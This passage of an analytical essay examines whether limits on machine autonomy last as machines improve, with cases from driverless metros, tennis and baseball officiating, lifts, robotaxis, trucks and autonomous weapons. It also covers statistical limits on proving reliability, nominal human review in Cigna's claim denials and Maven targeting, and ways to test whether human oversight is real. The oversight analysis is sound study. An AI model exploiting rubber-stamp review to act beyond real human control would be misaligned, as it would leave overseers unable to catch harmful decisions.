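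Driverless lines have still spread more slowly than the industry expected. The public transport association UITP counted 64 lines in 42 cities at the end of 2018, with a total length of 1,026 kilometres. In its *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020), UITP expected that length to triple by 2023 if confirmed projects kept to schedule. It reached 1,686 kilometres that year, or 9% of the world's metro length, according to Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030*. Railway Pro's *Study* reported a more recent count of over 2,300 kilometres by the operator RATP Dev, so the share is probably still little more than a tenth.

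New metro lines are easier to automate than old ones. Paris opened Line 14 without drivers in 1998. Converting an old line takes new signals, new or heavily modified trains, and barriers or sensors to protect the track at stations. International Railway Journal cites an earlier UITP estimate that the investment can pay for itself within a decade if the old equipment was due for replacement anyway. Paris converted Line 1, its oldest, between 2011 and 2012, and moved the drivers to other jobs after long negotiations with their unions.

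Many of London's deep, narrow tunnels have no walkway beside the track, and few of its platforms have doors. Transport for London estimated around 2020 that converting the whole Underground to driverless trains would cost about £7 billion, and considered this poor value. The drivers' unions would very likely have gone on strike over it. Their opposition alone might have stopped the change, but the cost already gave managers little reason to attempt it.

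A 2015 survey of driverless lines by Cohen and colleagues at Imperial College London found that the lines needed 30% to 70% fewer staff, though the savings on wages depended on whether the remaining staff earned more. Driverless lines have a good safety record, but it is hard to interpret because most of them are new and have platform doors. A study in Seoul found that such doors cut suicides at stations by 89%, and they work whether or not the train has a driver. Driverless trains also have their own failures, as in Yokohama in 2019, when a broken wire sent one backwards into a buffer, injuring 14 people.

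Trains on Washington's metro drove themselves, with an operator aboard, until 2009, when a fault in the train-detection system led to a collision that killed nine people. The metro then went back to manual driving for fifteen years, and managers began to restore automatic driving in December 2024.

London's cap is weaker evidence against the coupling claim than its age suggests. In 1968 the machine could drive the train, but it could not keep people off the track or lead passengers out of a stalled train. Other cities solved those problems with platform doors, walkways and remote control rooms, which London chose not to pay for.

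### Tennis and baseball

Tennis and American baseball both use Hawk-Eye, a system that tracks the ball with cameras around the court or field. Tennis replaced its line judges with the machine, while Major League Baseball (MLB) kept the umpire behind home plate and lets players appeal the umpire's calls to the machine.

Tennis also began with appeals. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a few calls per set, and Hawk-Eye's ruling was final. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, studied 698 men's matches from before and after this change. Hawk-Eye reports an average error of 3.6 millimetres. Before players could appeal, officials wrongly called "in" about a quarter of the balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line.

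Appeals led officials to call more close balls in. Their error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on balls just outside the line and fell by 4.1 points on balls just inside it. This is probably because a wrong "out" call stops the rally, so after a reversal the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and players may dispute that decision too. The tournaments were not randomly chosen, and the shift is less certain when the comparison includes only events that appear both before and after appeals were introduced. But officials also became more likely to call balls in within a match after the machine had reversed an "out" call. Almog and colleagues found no sign that officials became less accurate overall because they knew the machine would catch their errors.

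Players' appeals corrected only 34% of wrong "in" calls and 22% of wrong "out" calls within 100 millimetres of the line. A tournament that wanted every call to be right had good reason to let the machine make them all.

The ATP, the men's tour, first tried replacing line judges with machines in 2017, and many tournaments did the same during the pandemic. In April 2023 it announced that machines would replace line judges at all its events from 2025 (ATP Tour, 2023). Its research with players, fans and others had found that accuracy and consistency mattered most to them. Wimbledon, which normally used about 300 line judges according to Fortune (2024), made the same change in 2025. During a match that year, an operator switched off part of the system by mistake, and it missed three calls on one side of the court before anyone noticed. The club responded by removing the operators' ability to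 switch off the tracking during a match, and did not bring back the line judges.

The French Open is the only major tournament that still uses line judges. Its director, Amélie Mauresmo, argues that electronic line calling is not completely reliable on clay, a surface that changes with the weather. In 2026 an umpire inspected a mark and called a ball in at a crucial moment of Casper Ruud's fourth-round match, while the television tracking showed it out (Associated Press' *French Open chief Mauresmo backs human judgment after Ruud controversy* (2026)). Line judges aren't completely reliable either, and the men's and women's tours both use electronic line calling on clay. The French federation also takes pride in the officials it trains. It admitted to LaPresse (2025) that "the players are driving the train" and could force a change if they all refused to play without electronic line calling.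 So far they have not pressed for it.

In baseball, the players were the ones who did not want full automation. The plate umpire decides whether each pitch that the batter leaves alone passed through the strike zone, an imaginary rectangle above home plate. By the count in FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update*, umpires got a record 92.83% of these calls right in 2025 and missed about 10.9 a game. Top-level minor league teams had by then tried both a version in which the machine called every pitch and one with appeals. A league survey, reported in ESPN's *ABS challenge system set to fully be used in Triple-A*, gave these results:

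| Preferred system | Players and other team personnel | Fans |
|---|---|---|
| Umpire, with appeals to the machine | 61% | 47% |
| Umpire alone | 28% | 30% |
| Machine calls every pitch | 11% | 23% |

Part of the players' reason was that full automation would make a catching skill worthless. A skilled catcher can receive a pitch just outside the zone so that it looks like a strike. In theScore's *The robots are coming and MLBers prefer a challenge*, Corbin Burnes, a pitcher on the league's rules committee, said that many players owed some of their value to this skill. The trials of full automation had also produced more walks and slower games.

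The committee that approved the appeals had six owners, four players and one umpire. MLB (2025) called the players' "strong preference" for appeals a key factor in its choice. The league also published a fan survey from spring training in which 69% preferred appeals to umpires alone. The survey did not offer full automation as an option, so it doesn't show whether fans would prefer that to appeals.

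Each team starts a game with two appeals and keeps those it wins. In the first season, players made 10,557 appeals and won 54% of them, according to the Associated Press's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). That is about 2.3 corrected calls a game, or roughly a fifth of the mistakes umpires made in 2025. The umpires may also have improved. The league put their accuracy early in the season at 93.5%, up from 92.7% at the same point a year earlier, Bleacher Report noted.

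South Korea's top league has let a machine call every pitch since 2024, so the technology did not force American baseball to keep human umpires. A missed call hurts nobody, so a league can keep umpires simply because it likes them. But American umpires lack the final authority that airline captains have. A captain can overrule the autopilot. An umpire makes the first call, but the machine can overrule it, and nobody can overrule the machine.

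### Why lift attendants outlasted the first automatic lifts

Lifts that passengers could operate with push buttons appeared in private houses and small apartment buildings in the 1890s (Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*), but most big office buildings still had attendants at the end of the 1940s. People who expect a long delay before AI systems work alone sometimes cite this half-century gap.

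Much of the gap reflects the limits of the early machines. A simple push-button lift answered one call at a time, which worked in a house but not in an office tower during the morning rush. An attendant in a tower had to level the car with the floor, work the doors and decide which calls to answer. Machines took over these tasks one by one. In 1925 Otis engineers completed a system that managed traffic automatically. Gray's *The History of Operatorless Elevators* describes lifts with dual controls, which ran by themselves in quiet periods and had attendants in busy ones. An engineer's timeline quoted by The Health Care Blog dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless lift, in a Dallas office building, to 1950. The 1950 date can only be right for large modern buildings, because private lifts already ran without operators in the 1890s.

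Passengers also had to accept lifts without attendants. When the first ones appeared, people "walked in and looked and walked right back out", the historian Lee Gray said in a podcast quoted by Gizmodo. Attendants had reassured passengers as well as driving the lift, according to Elevator World's *The Same as It Was*. Manufacturers offered substitutes for that reassurance, such as telephones, stop buttons and recorded voices.

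The popular account credits the switch to automatic lifts to a strike by New York's lift attendants and other building workers in September 1945. According to Gizmodo, the strike kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs and cost $100 million in lost taxes. The Timaru Herald's *Lift Workers' Strike* (1945) reported that both sides accepted arbitration on the fifth day. Building owners had learned how much harm a few thousand attendants could do, which gave them a reason to buy lifts that didn't need attendants.

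The dates support only a modest role for the strike. New York still had 35,000 lift operators in 1950, five years after the strike. The number had fallen to 10,000 by 1963, according to a union president quoted in Realtime1960s, a site that republishes the news of that decade. The steep fall came after automatic doors and better traffic control had made attendants unnecessary in busy towers, and every owner who installed them saved a wage. The strike probably made owners keener to buy automatic lifts because the technology was nearly ready, but a similar strike in 1900 would have had little effect.

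In 1963 some women still refused to board an empty lift, but by then they feared being alone with a stranger rather than the machine. Owners put cameras in some of the lifts and dismissed the attendants. The World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated in the last 60* (2017) reports the economist James Bessen's finding that lift operator was the only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census that automation had eliminated.

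Lift attendants, like flight engineers, had no lasting protection once the machine did their whole job. Each building owner could decide alone to remove them, without losing tenants, changing a national law or persuading other countries.

### Taxis without drivers, trucks with them

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, began testing cars with nobody in the driver's seat on public roads in Arizona in 2017. It opened a driverless taxi service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020. In August 2023, California let Waymo and its rival Cruise charge for driverless rides at all hours across San Francisco. City officials objected that the cars had blocked fire engines, but the state had the authority to decide.

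Two months later, another driver's car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the taxi business the following year. Waymo kept its permits, so the state could restore a limit for one company without banning the technology.

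Waymo has since made its safety record its main argument. Its own researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer injuries to pedestrians. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found a similar gap in injury claims over 25 million miles. Waymo has not yet driven far enough to compare death rates. American drivers kill somebody a little more than once per 100 million miles, and researchers at RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it did no worse. Waymo had driven 127 million miles by September 2025.

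Good averages can also hide specific faults. In late 2025 Waymo had to recall its software because its taxis kept passing stopped school buses in Austin, which is illegal since children may be crossing.

Carmakers could collect this evidence because a test car puts few people at risk, and states let the companies start small, with a person at the wheel. That person was not always an effective safeguard. In Arizona in 2018, the safety driver of an Uber test car was watching a video on a phone when the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing the road with a bicycle.

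Permission for driverless cars still depends on the state. New York requires a human at the wheel, and in February 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul dropped a proposal to allow driverless taxis outside New York City because it lacked support in the legislature. Texas has allowed driverless vehicles since 2017, and a 2025 law requires companies to get the state's authorisation.

Self-driving heavy trucks have met more resistance. They do more damage in a crash, and truck drivers have a strong union, the Teamsters. California's legislature voted in 2023 to require a trained human in every self-driving vehicle over 10,001 pounds, and passed a similar bill in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both, arguing that the state's regulators could already set the rules. Those regulators had kept driverless trucks off the road, but in April 2025 they proposed allowing them in stages, starting with tests with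 a driver aboard. The driver requirement the union wanted would have been a cap in the full sense, since it set no level of safety at which the driver could leave, while the regulators' limit looks more like a trial period.

In the spring of 2025, the company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver. Within weeks it put a person back in the front seat because Paccar, the trucks' manufacturer, was worried about prototype parts in them and asked for the change. No regulator had demanded it. Aurora said the person was not needed for safety and would not drive.

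A federal rule delayed driverless trucks almost by accident. It requires the driver of a stopped truck to put warning triangles on the road, and a driverless truck has nobody aboard to do this. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, asked for an exemption. Regulators refused in late 2024, then allowed flashing lights on the cab instead in October 2025.

### Weapons that select their own targets

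Some weapons have fired without a human decision on each shot for decades. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, lists the Navy's Phalanx gun and Aegis system, the Army's Patriot missiles and the Harpy, a drone that circles until it finds a radar to attack. A missile that skims the sea towards a ship leaves the crew seconds to react, so a rule requiring approval for every shot would defeat the gun's purpose. Phalanx had an automatic mode when the first ships received it in 1980, so there was hardly a cap to remove.

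American policy has never banned weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop. The appropriate level may vary with the weapon and the situation, and a commander's decision to switch a weapon on can count as human judgement. A new weapon of this kind generally needs approval from senior officials before development and again before troops receive it. The directive also requires realistic testing, training and compliance with the laws of war.

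Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including ones that defend a base or vehicle against sudden attacks while an operator supervises. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. The directive is therefore a procedure for granting autonomy, whereas the nuclear pledges are commitments to keep a human in the decision itself.

Supervision has often given people little real control at these speeds. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing its two crew. The operator had less than ten seconds to decide. The Army then told its crews to keep launchers on standby, so that firing would take a deliberate step. Days later a commander ordered launchers made ready, apparently not realising or remembering that this would let the system fire automatically. It shot down an American Navy jet, killing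 the pilot.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to guarantee people at least five seconds before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence and a waiver for commanders. The group cites research that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation. But it also argues that at ten seconds or less, as with the Patriots, the difference between manual and automatic modes is meaningless. By that reasoning, a five-second pause would usually be a cap in name only. The group makes a stronger point, taken from the analyst Paul Scharre, that many attacks are less urgent and a person could approve the target without much delay.

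Jamming also pushes armies towards autonomy, because it can make human control impossible rather than just slow. In Ukraine, pilots steer small explosive drones by video, and both sides jam the radio link. The signal often fails in the last few hundred metres, as the drone drops low, so Ukrainian companies sell modules that let the pilot mark a target and leave the final approach to software. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that this kind of autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army at war would find it very hard to refuse a gain of that size.

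A human still chose the target in these attacks, so most of the drones are semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definitions. Both armies now also counter jamming by flying many drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which jammers cannot affect and which keeps the pilot in control until impact. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but it shows that a human can stay in control without a radio link. There are fewer alternatives to autonomy when the problem is speed. A defender facing dozens of incoming drones may have too few operators to approve each shot, and would then have to either supervise the defences without approving each shot or let some drones through.

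In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed whether a supplier could set a limit that the government had not. The Pentagon was already using Anthropic's Claude models, including through the Maven targeting system, and wanted the right to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a label that can keep contractors from using its products in defence work. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

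The Pentagon argued that elected officials and the law, not a vendor, should decide how the armed forces fight. Americans for Responsible Innovation sees the dispute as one more sign that the Pentagon considers moving slowly worse than moving before it has settled the safety questions. Both can be true, since it is somewhat odd for a private company to set limits on a democratic government's weapons, and the law that the Pentagon offered as the limit does not forbid weapons that choose their own targets.

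Anthropic's refusal was also narrower than headlines suggested. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence but that current AI systems were not reliable enough for them, and he offered to help improve their reliability. A limit on those terms would end once the systems were reliable enough, so it fits the delayed form of the coupling claim. The refusal also bound only Anthropic. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The published wording barred OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or policy requires human control, but Directive 3000.09 often does not require it.

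### Held, fell quickly, fell late

How long a cap lasted depends on where you start counting. Lift attendants lasted some sixty years after the first push button. Owners began to do without them about 25 years after a machine could manage the traffic in a tall building, and perhaps only a few years after automatic doors arrived. The table counts from the point at which the machine could do most of the job in its setting.

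| Outcome | Case | Timing | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held | Operators on London's Underground | Since 1968 | The cost of refitting old tunnels, with unions opposed |
| Held | Line judges at the French Open | Through 2026, after the other majors had switched | The federation's preference, doubts about clay, little pressure from players |
| Held in part | Baseball's plate umpire | First season of appeals in 2026 | Players and fans disliked full automation, but the machine wins every appeal |
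| Fell quickly | Drivers in taxis, in some American states | Three years from the first tests with an empty seat to public service | State permits, then a good safety record |
| Fell quickly | Approval of each shot by ships' defensive guns | Automatic from 1980 | Too little time for a human to act |
| Fell after a long delay | Lift attendants | About 25 years from automatic traffic control to the first large building without them | Better doors and controls, wages, and probably the 1945 strike |
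| Fell after a long delay | Line judges in most professional tennis | 19 years from the first appeals to the tour-wide change | Accuracy, after the pandemic had spread the system |
| Fell after a long delay | Drivers on Line 1 in Paris | 29 years after Lille's driverless metro | Old equipment due for renewal, and a deal with the unions |

Heavy trucks and weapons that search for targets on their own don't belong in any of these groups yet. The limits on trucks have been loosening, and the limit on weapons was never firm. In both fields, the people who want to keep a human involved are asking for a rule that does not depend on how well the machine performs. By spring 2026, neither California nor the Pentagon had agreed to one.

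## Are these real counterexamples?

Sceptics can dismiss most of these fields by arguing either that the machine could never do the whole job, so nobody held it back, or that it already does the job while a human signs for it. Each argument is right about some fields. A real counterexample needs a machine that could do the whole job about as well as people, a human who really makes the decision, and a limit that lasted while the machine improved.

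### Good on average, unproven in emergencies

An autopilot that could fly a whole airline flight alone and crashed on one flight in a million would almost certainly perform perfectly in every demonstration. But airlines operate roughly 40 million flights a year, so it would crash about 40 times annually. In most recent years, airlines have had fewer than ten fatal accidents worldwide. A machine can match human pilots on nearly every flight and still be much more dangerous, because safety depends on the few flights where something goes badly wrong.

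*Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) gives a reason to expect machines to do worst on those flights. The article ranks tasks by how much uncertainty they involve. Keeping a car in its lane is a skill, and stopping at a stop sign means following a rule. Recognising a stop sign half hidden by leaves takes knowledge of what is probably behind them, and sorting out several contradictory signs takes expert judgement. Cummings argued that machine learning did well on skills but could not fill gaps from context. In one crash, a lorry driver backed slowly towards a driverless shuttle, expecting it to back up too. The shuttle had no rule for this and could not reverse.

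Part of this argument is outdated. Cummings thought such negotiation between drivers would stay beyond machine learning for the foreseeable future, but Waymo's taxis now carry passengers through San Francisco with fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The article's warning that an impressive demonstration is no substitute for testing still applies.

Capability includes reliability, so on this view autonomy in the cockpit did match capability. The aircraft could handle the routine part of the job, and regulators allowed it to do so. Nobody had shown that it could handle the rest, and the European study of reduced crews concluded roughly the same. The same objection applies to MYCIN, which chose antibiotics as well as specialists did but relied on people to examine the patient.

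### Three billion hours

Showing that a machine rarely fails takes a surprising amount of evidence. Suppose that it completes *n* trials without a failure, and that its true chance of failing on each trial is *p*. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would make the clean record less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for a small *p* gives

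*p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* trials without a failure, one can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

Airbus made more than 500 flights in its A350 project. Even if the aircraft had flown itself perfectly on 500 of them, that record would rule out only failure rates above about one in 167 flights.

Aviation regulators expect each type of failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which they usually interpret as no more than once in a billion flight hours. Proving this by flying would take about three billion hours without that failure. If the world's 40 million yearly flights last two hours on average, airlines fly about 80 million hours a year, so the test would take all the world's airliners almost 40 years.

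The software would also have to stay the same throughout. Cummings cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose makers relied too much on the long record of earlier 737s. That record was no evidence about the MAX's new control software, which was nothing like the old and contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

Manufacturers instead calculate reliability from the parts. If each of two independent computers fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. But the calculation is wrong if both computers run software with the same mistake. It also requires a list of the ways the system can fail. Engineers can make such a list for a pump or a sensor, but it is much harder to make one for a machine that must decide what to do in an emergency nobody foresaw.

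### What driverless cars added

RAND's 2016 estimate that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death comes from the same formula. American drivers were then killing about 1.09 people per 100 million miles, and three divided by that rate is 275 million. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. RAND calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles.

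This made proof in advance look hopeless, but some states did not wait for it, which allowed Waymo to cover nearly half the distance in about five years of public service.

Researchers also learned a lot from less serious crashes. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so by RAND's formula, fewer than four million miles without an injury would show that a fleet did no worse than human drivers. No large fleet will avoid injuries altogether, but they are common enough to compare its injury rate with that of human drivers. This still assumes that a car that injures fewer people also kills fewer, which is plausible but could be wrong if the machine's rare mistakes are unusually severe.

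### A test that a good machine would fail

Nobody asks pilots to show that they crash less than once in a billion hours. Airlines today have about one fatal accident every ten million hours, based on eight in 80 million. To show that it matched this record, a new system would need to fly about 30 million hours without a fatal accident. If regulators allowed it, a fleet of 500 airliners, each flying 4,000 hours a year, could do this in 15 years.

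Even this lower standard is stricter than it looks. It is very good at keeping out dangerous machines, but it would also reject most machines that are only as safe as today's crews. Such a machine would have three fatal accidents in 30 million hours on average, and only a 5% chance of having none. A machine ten times safer would still fail about a quarter of the time.

The best reply to the reliability objection is that regulators cap a machine's authority, whether or not they mean to, when they demand proof that even a capable machine could not supply. Such a demand would hold even if the machine were good enough. The two-pilot rule works partly this way, since it prevents the flights that would produce the evidence.

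But the reply shows only that the rule would keep out a capable machine, not that one exists. If no aircraft can yet replace the second pilot, dropping the demand for proof would only cause more accidents. Regulators can also gather evidence without giving up the rule, by recording what a machine would decide and comparing that with what people actually decide. EASA's plan to try its "smart cockpit" with two pilots aboard is similar. Such comparisons can reveal bad decisions, but not always what those decisions would have led to, and they provide little evidence about emergencies because emergencies are rare.

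The objection is weaker in fields where the machine has already done the same work elsewhere. Electronic line calling works on clay at other professional tournaments, but the French Open still uses line judges. Cameras tracked pitches in every major league ballpark from 2008, and machines were calling every pitch in South Korea by 2024. American umpires still made the final call on each pitch through 2025. New York still requires a human at the wheel of a taxi, although Waymo's driverless taxis have a good record in other large cities.

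### The insurance doctors who clicked "submit"

People who accept that machines became good enough can still object that humans make the decisions only in name. The best-documented example comes from health insurance. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum used internal records and interviews with former employees to report how the insurer Cigna handled these reviews.

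A program called PXDX checked the diagnosis on each claim against a list of those for which Cigna would pay for that test or treatment. If the diagnosis was not on the list, the program marked the claim for denial and a company doctor signed the denial, usually without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 of them. Another, a former Cigna doctor, said that it took ten seconds to submit 50 at a time.

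Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that the process rejected claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that no patient lost care, because the reviews came after treatment. But Alan Muney, the doctor whose team designed the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. In July 2023 patients brought a class action accusing Cigna of breaking a California law that requires individual review, according to News 12 (2023).

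A quick review can still be useful, since a doctor can spot an absurd dose in two seconds. The Cigna figure is so damaging because the doctors did not have the patient's records in front of them, so more time would not have helped much. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because there was no earlier record of a deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read the file and reversed the decision. Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal.

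The review became so thin for financial reasons. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Former executives said an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. With a proper review, many of these denials would have cost Cigna more than they saved.

PXDX was a simple machine that checked codes against a list and used no other information about the patient. It still made decisions that the law reserved for doctors, so its autonomy far exceeded its capability. That undermines the hope that a legal requirement keeps a human in charge, but it is also evidence against the idea that machines gain autonomy by becoming good at the job.

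### A thousand targets in a day

Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon, puts drone video, satellite images, radar data and other intelligence on one map. It marks possible targets and suggests which weapons could hit each one, and an officer can order the strike from the same screen. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, about ten times what had been possible before. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched a cell of over 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* puts the total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

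A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but nobody had to decide at that pace, because officers worked in parallel and had prepared many of the targets before the war. Still, when the number of targets rises tenfold, officers have less time to review each one unless the number of reviewers also rises tenfold.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, said that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report in the Philadelphia Inquirer, describes the usual process. Somebody nominates a target, military lawyers review it, and a commander, typically a three-star officer, approves it. On paper this is a much stronger check than Cigna's.

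On 28 February, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media put it at 175 or more. The building had once belonged to a naval base, but satellite images showed that by 2016 it had its own wall and entrances. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry reportedly found that the United States was responsible and may have used outdated data.

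Accounts of the causes differ. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officials and others blamed the analysts who had compiled the target list over many years. They thought AI would have been less likely to make this mistake, since an internet search could have revealed the school. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls AI's role unclear, though it describes a preliminary military assessment that the school was on an AI-generated list that lacked adequate human supervision.

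In July, three sources told CNN that the targeting platform itself had repeatedly displayed warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that senior officials had bypassed them for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). If so, the officials ignored the machine's warnings when heeding them would have slowed them down, rather than following the machine too readily.

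A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the target was the school building, rather than a neighbouring military site. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's finding of "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Outdated data could explain why somebody aimed at the building, but would not excuse a failure to check. President Trump has said he doesn't think American forces did it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

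The strike therefore shows that several layers of human approval can miss a fact that was visible from space for a decade, but not that the human role in Maven is nominal. People made such errors before Maven. O'Connor recalls the American warship *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The stronger worry is scale. If a check misses one mistaken target in a thousand, the military does ten times the harm by striking ten times as many targets.

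Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that officers have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review each target. But CSIS thinks Maven can speed up decisions without making the analysis worse. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that they had spent about 20 seconds on each person in Gaza whom a program called Lavender marked as a militant, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military said its analysts examined every target independently.

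Maven was also not clearly better than the people it sped up. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and reported by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. CSIS reports that the system has improved a lot since then. Even so, the military seems to have adopted it mainly for its speed.

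### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, the person closest to the accident absorbs the blame, which protects the reputations of the technology and the company that made it.

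One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots had to take over a confusing aircraft at night, with little practice flying it by hand at cruising altitude. They stalled it, and all 228 people aboard died. Much of the public discussion blamed the pilots, although the designers had built a system that returned control to the crew at the hardest moment.

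Joichi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, applied the idea to cars in the National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018). A driver on a dull road may not realistically be able to keep paying attention while the car steers, but is still responsible if it crashes. The 2018 Uber crash in Arizona had much the same result. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, while prosecutors decided that Uber had committed no crime. The example is imperfect because a person who had been watching the road instead of a phone might have stopped the car.

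Moral crumple zones help explain why a nominal cap can last so long. A company may want a human signature because the signer takes on some of the liability, even if the signer decides nothing. A human's name on a decision is therefore weak evidence that the human made it. Utah's promise not to punish a doctor who is only "the named prescriber" is unusual because it separates signing from liability.

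Blame also affects how people use the power they do have. Ito pointed out that it is "a huge risk to override a machine and then be wrong." A doctor who harms a patient by following a program's advice can cite that advice in defence, but has no such defence if the harm came from rejecting it. If employers and courts judge mistaken overrides more harshly than mistaken compliance, people will follow the machine's advice more often than the evidence warrants.

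The term is easy to overuse, though. Cigna's doctors signed the denials, but the errors harmed patients, and the doctors mostly escaped blame. In Minab, officials who blamed human analysts may have been protecting a favoured program, or they may have been right. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing who had the information and whether they had the time and authority to act on it.

### What a rare veto is worth

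A human who almost never overrules the machine can still be useful, as Petrov was when he rejected one warning. Suppose a reviewer rejects ten of a machine's 10,000 proposals, and nine of those ten were fine but the other would have cost a billion dollars. The reviewer is wrong in most disagreements with the machine but is still worth far more than his or her salary.

For the same reason, frequent overruling does not prove that oversight works. Clinicians often override drug safety alerts, but many of those alerts are trivial. A reviewer who rejected proposals at random would also overrule the machine often.

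People can also delay a decision without refusing it. Utah's reviewing doctors did this when they asked for more information before a renewal. A commander who is unsure about a target can often wait for a newer photograph. Delay is most useful when waiting does little harm and the action is hard to undo, as with a strike on a building, which can't move in the meantime.

The possibility of a veto can change proposals even when nobody rejects them. Tennis offers some evidence, although there the machine checks the humans. Officials called close balls differently once players could appeal to Hawk-Eye. A company that expects doctors to read the files will probably send them fewer bad denials.

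Planting errors is a better way to find out whether a reviewer is really checking. Airport security services insert images of fake weapons into screeners' X-ray pictures and count how many the screeners catch. A hospital or an insurer could likewise plant faulty proposals among the real ones, as long as it removed them before anyone acted on them. Cigna's doctors, for example, could not have caught a planted error that showed only in a medical record they never opened. As with machines, if a reviewer misses all of 60 planted errors, one can be 95% confident that the reviewer catches fewer than about 5% of similar errors.

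These replies justify counting the human role as real in some fields, but only where the person has the relevant information, enough time to use it, and the authority to say no. A Patriot operator with less than ten seconds did not have enough time, regardless of the authority given in the manual.

### Which cases pass

In the table, the three tests apply to the decision in dispute, such as calling a pitch, rather than to the person's whole job.

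| Case | Could the machine do it as well? | Does a human really decide? | Did the limit last as the machine improved? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line judges at the French Open | Yes, judging by other clay tournaments | Yes | Yes, though only briefly on clay | Passes |
| Baseball's plate umpire, to 2025 | Yes, at least by the end | Yes | Yes, for some 17 years | Passes, but the limit has since loosened |
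| Taxi drivers in New York | Probably, judging by other cities | Yes | Yes, for a few years | Nearly passes |
| Two pilots in airliners | Nobody has shown it | Yes | Yes | Passes in part |
| Nuclear launch | Nobody can test it | Yes, as far as outsiders know | Yes | Passes in part |
| Prescribing | For some drug choices and simple renewals, perhaps | Usually, but some renewals get little attention | Yes, until Utah's trial | Passes in part |
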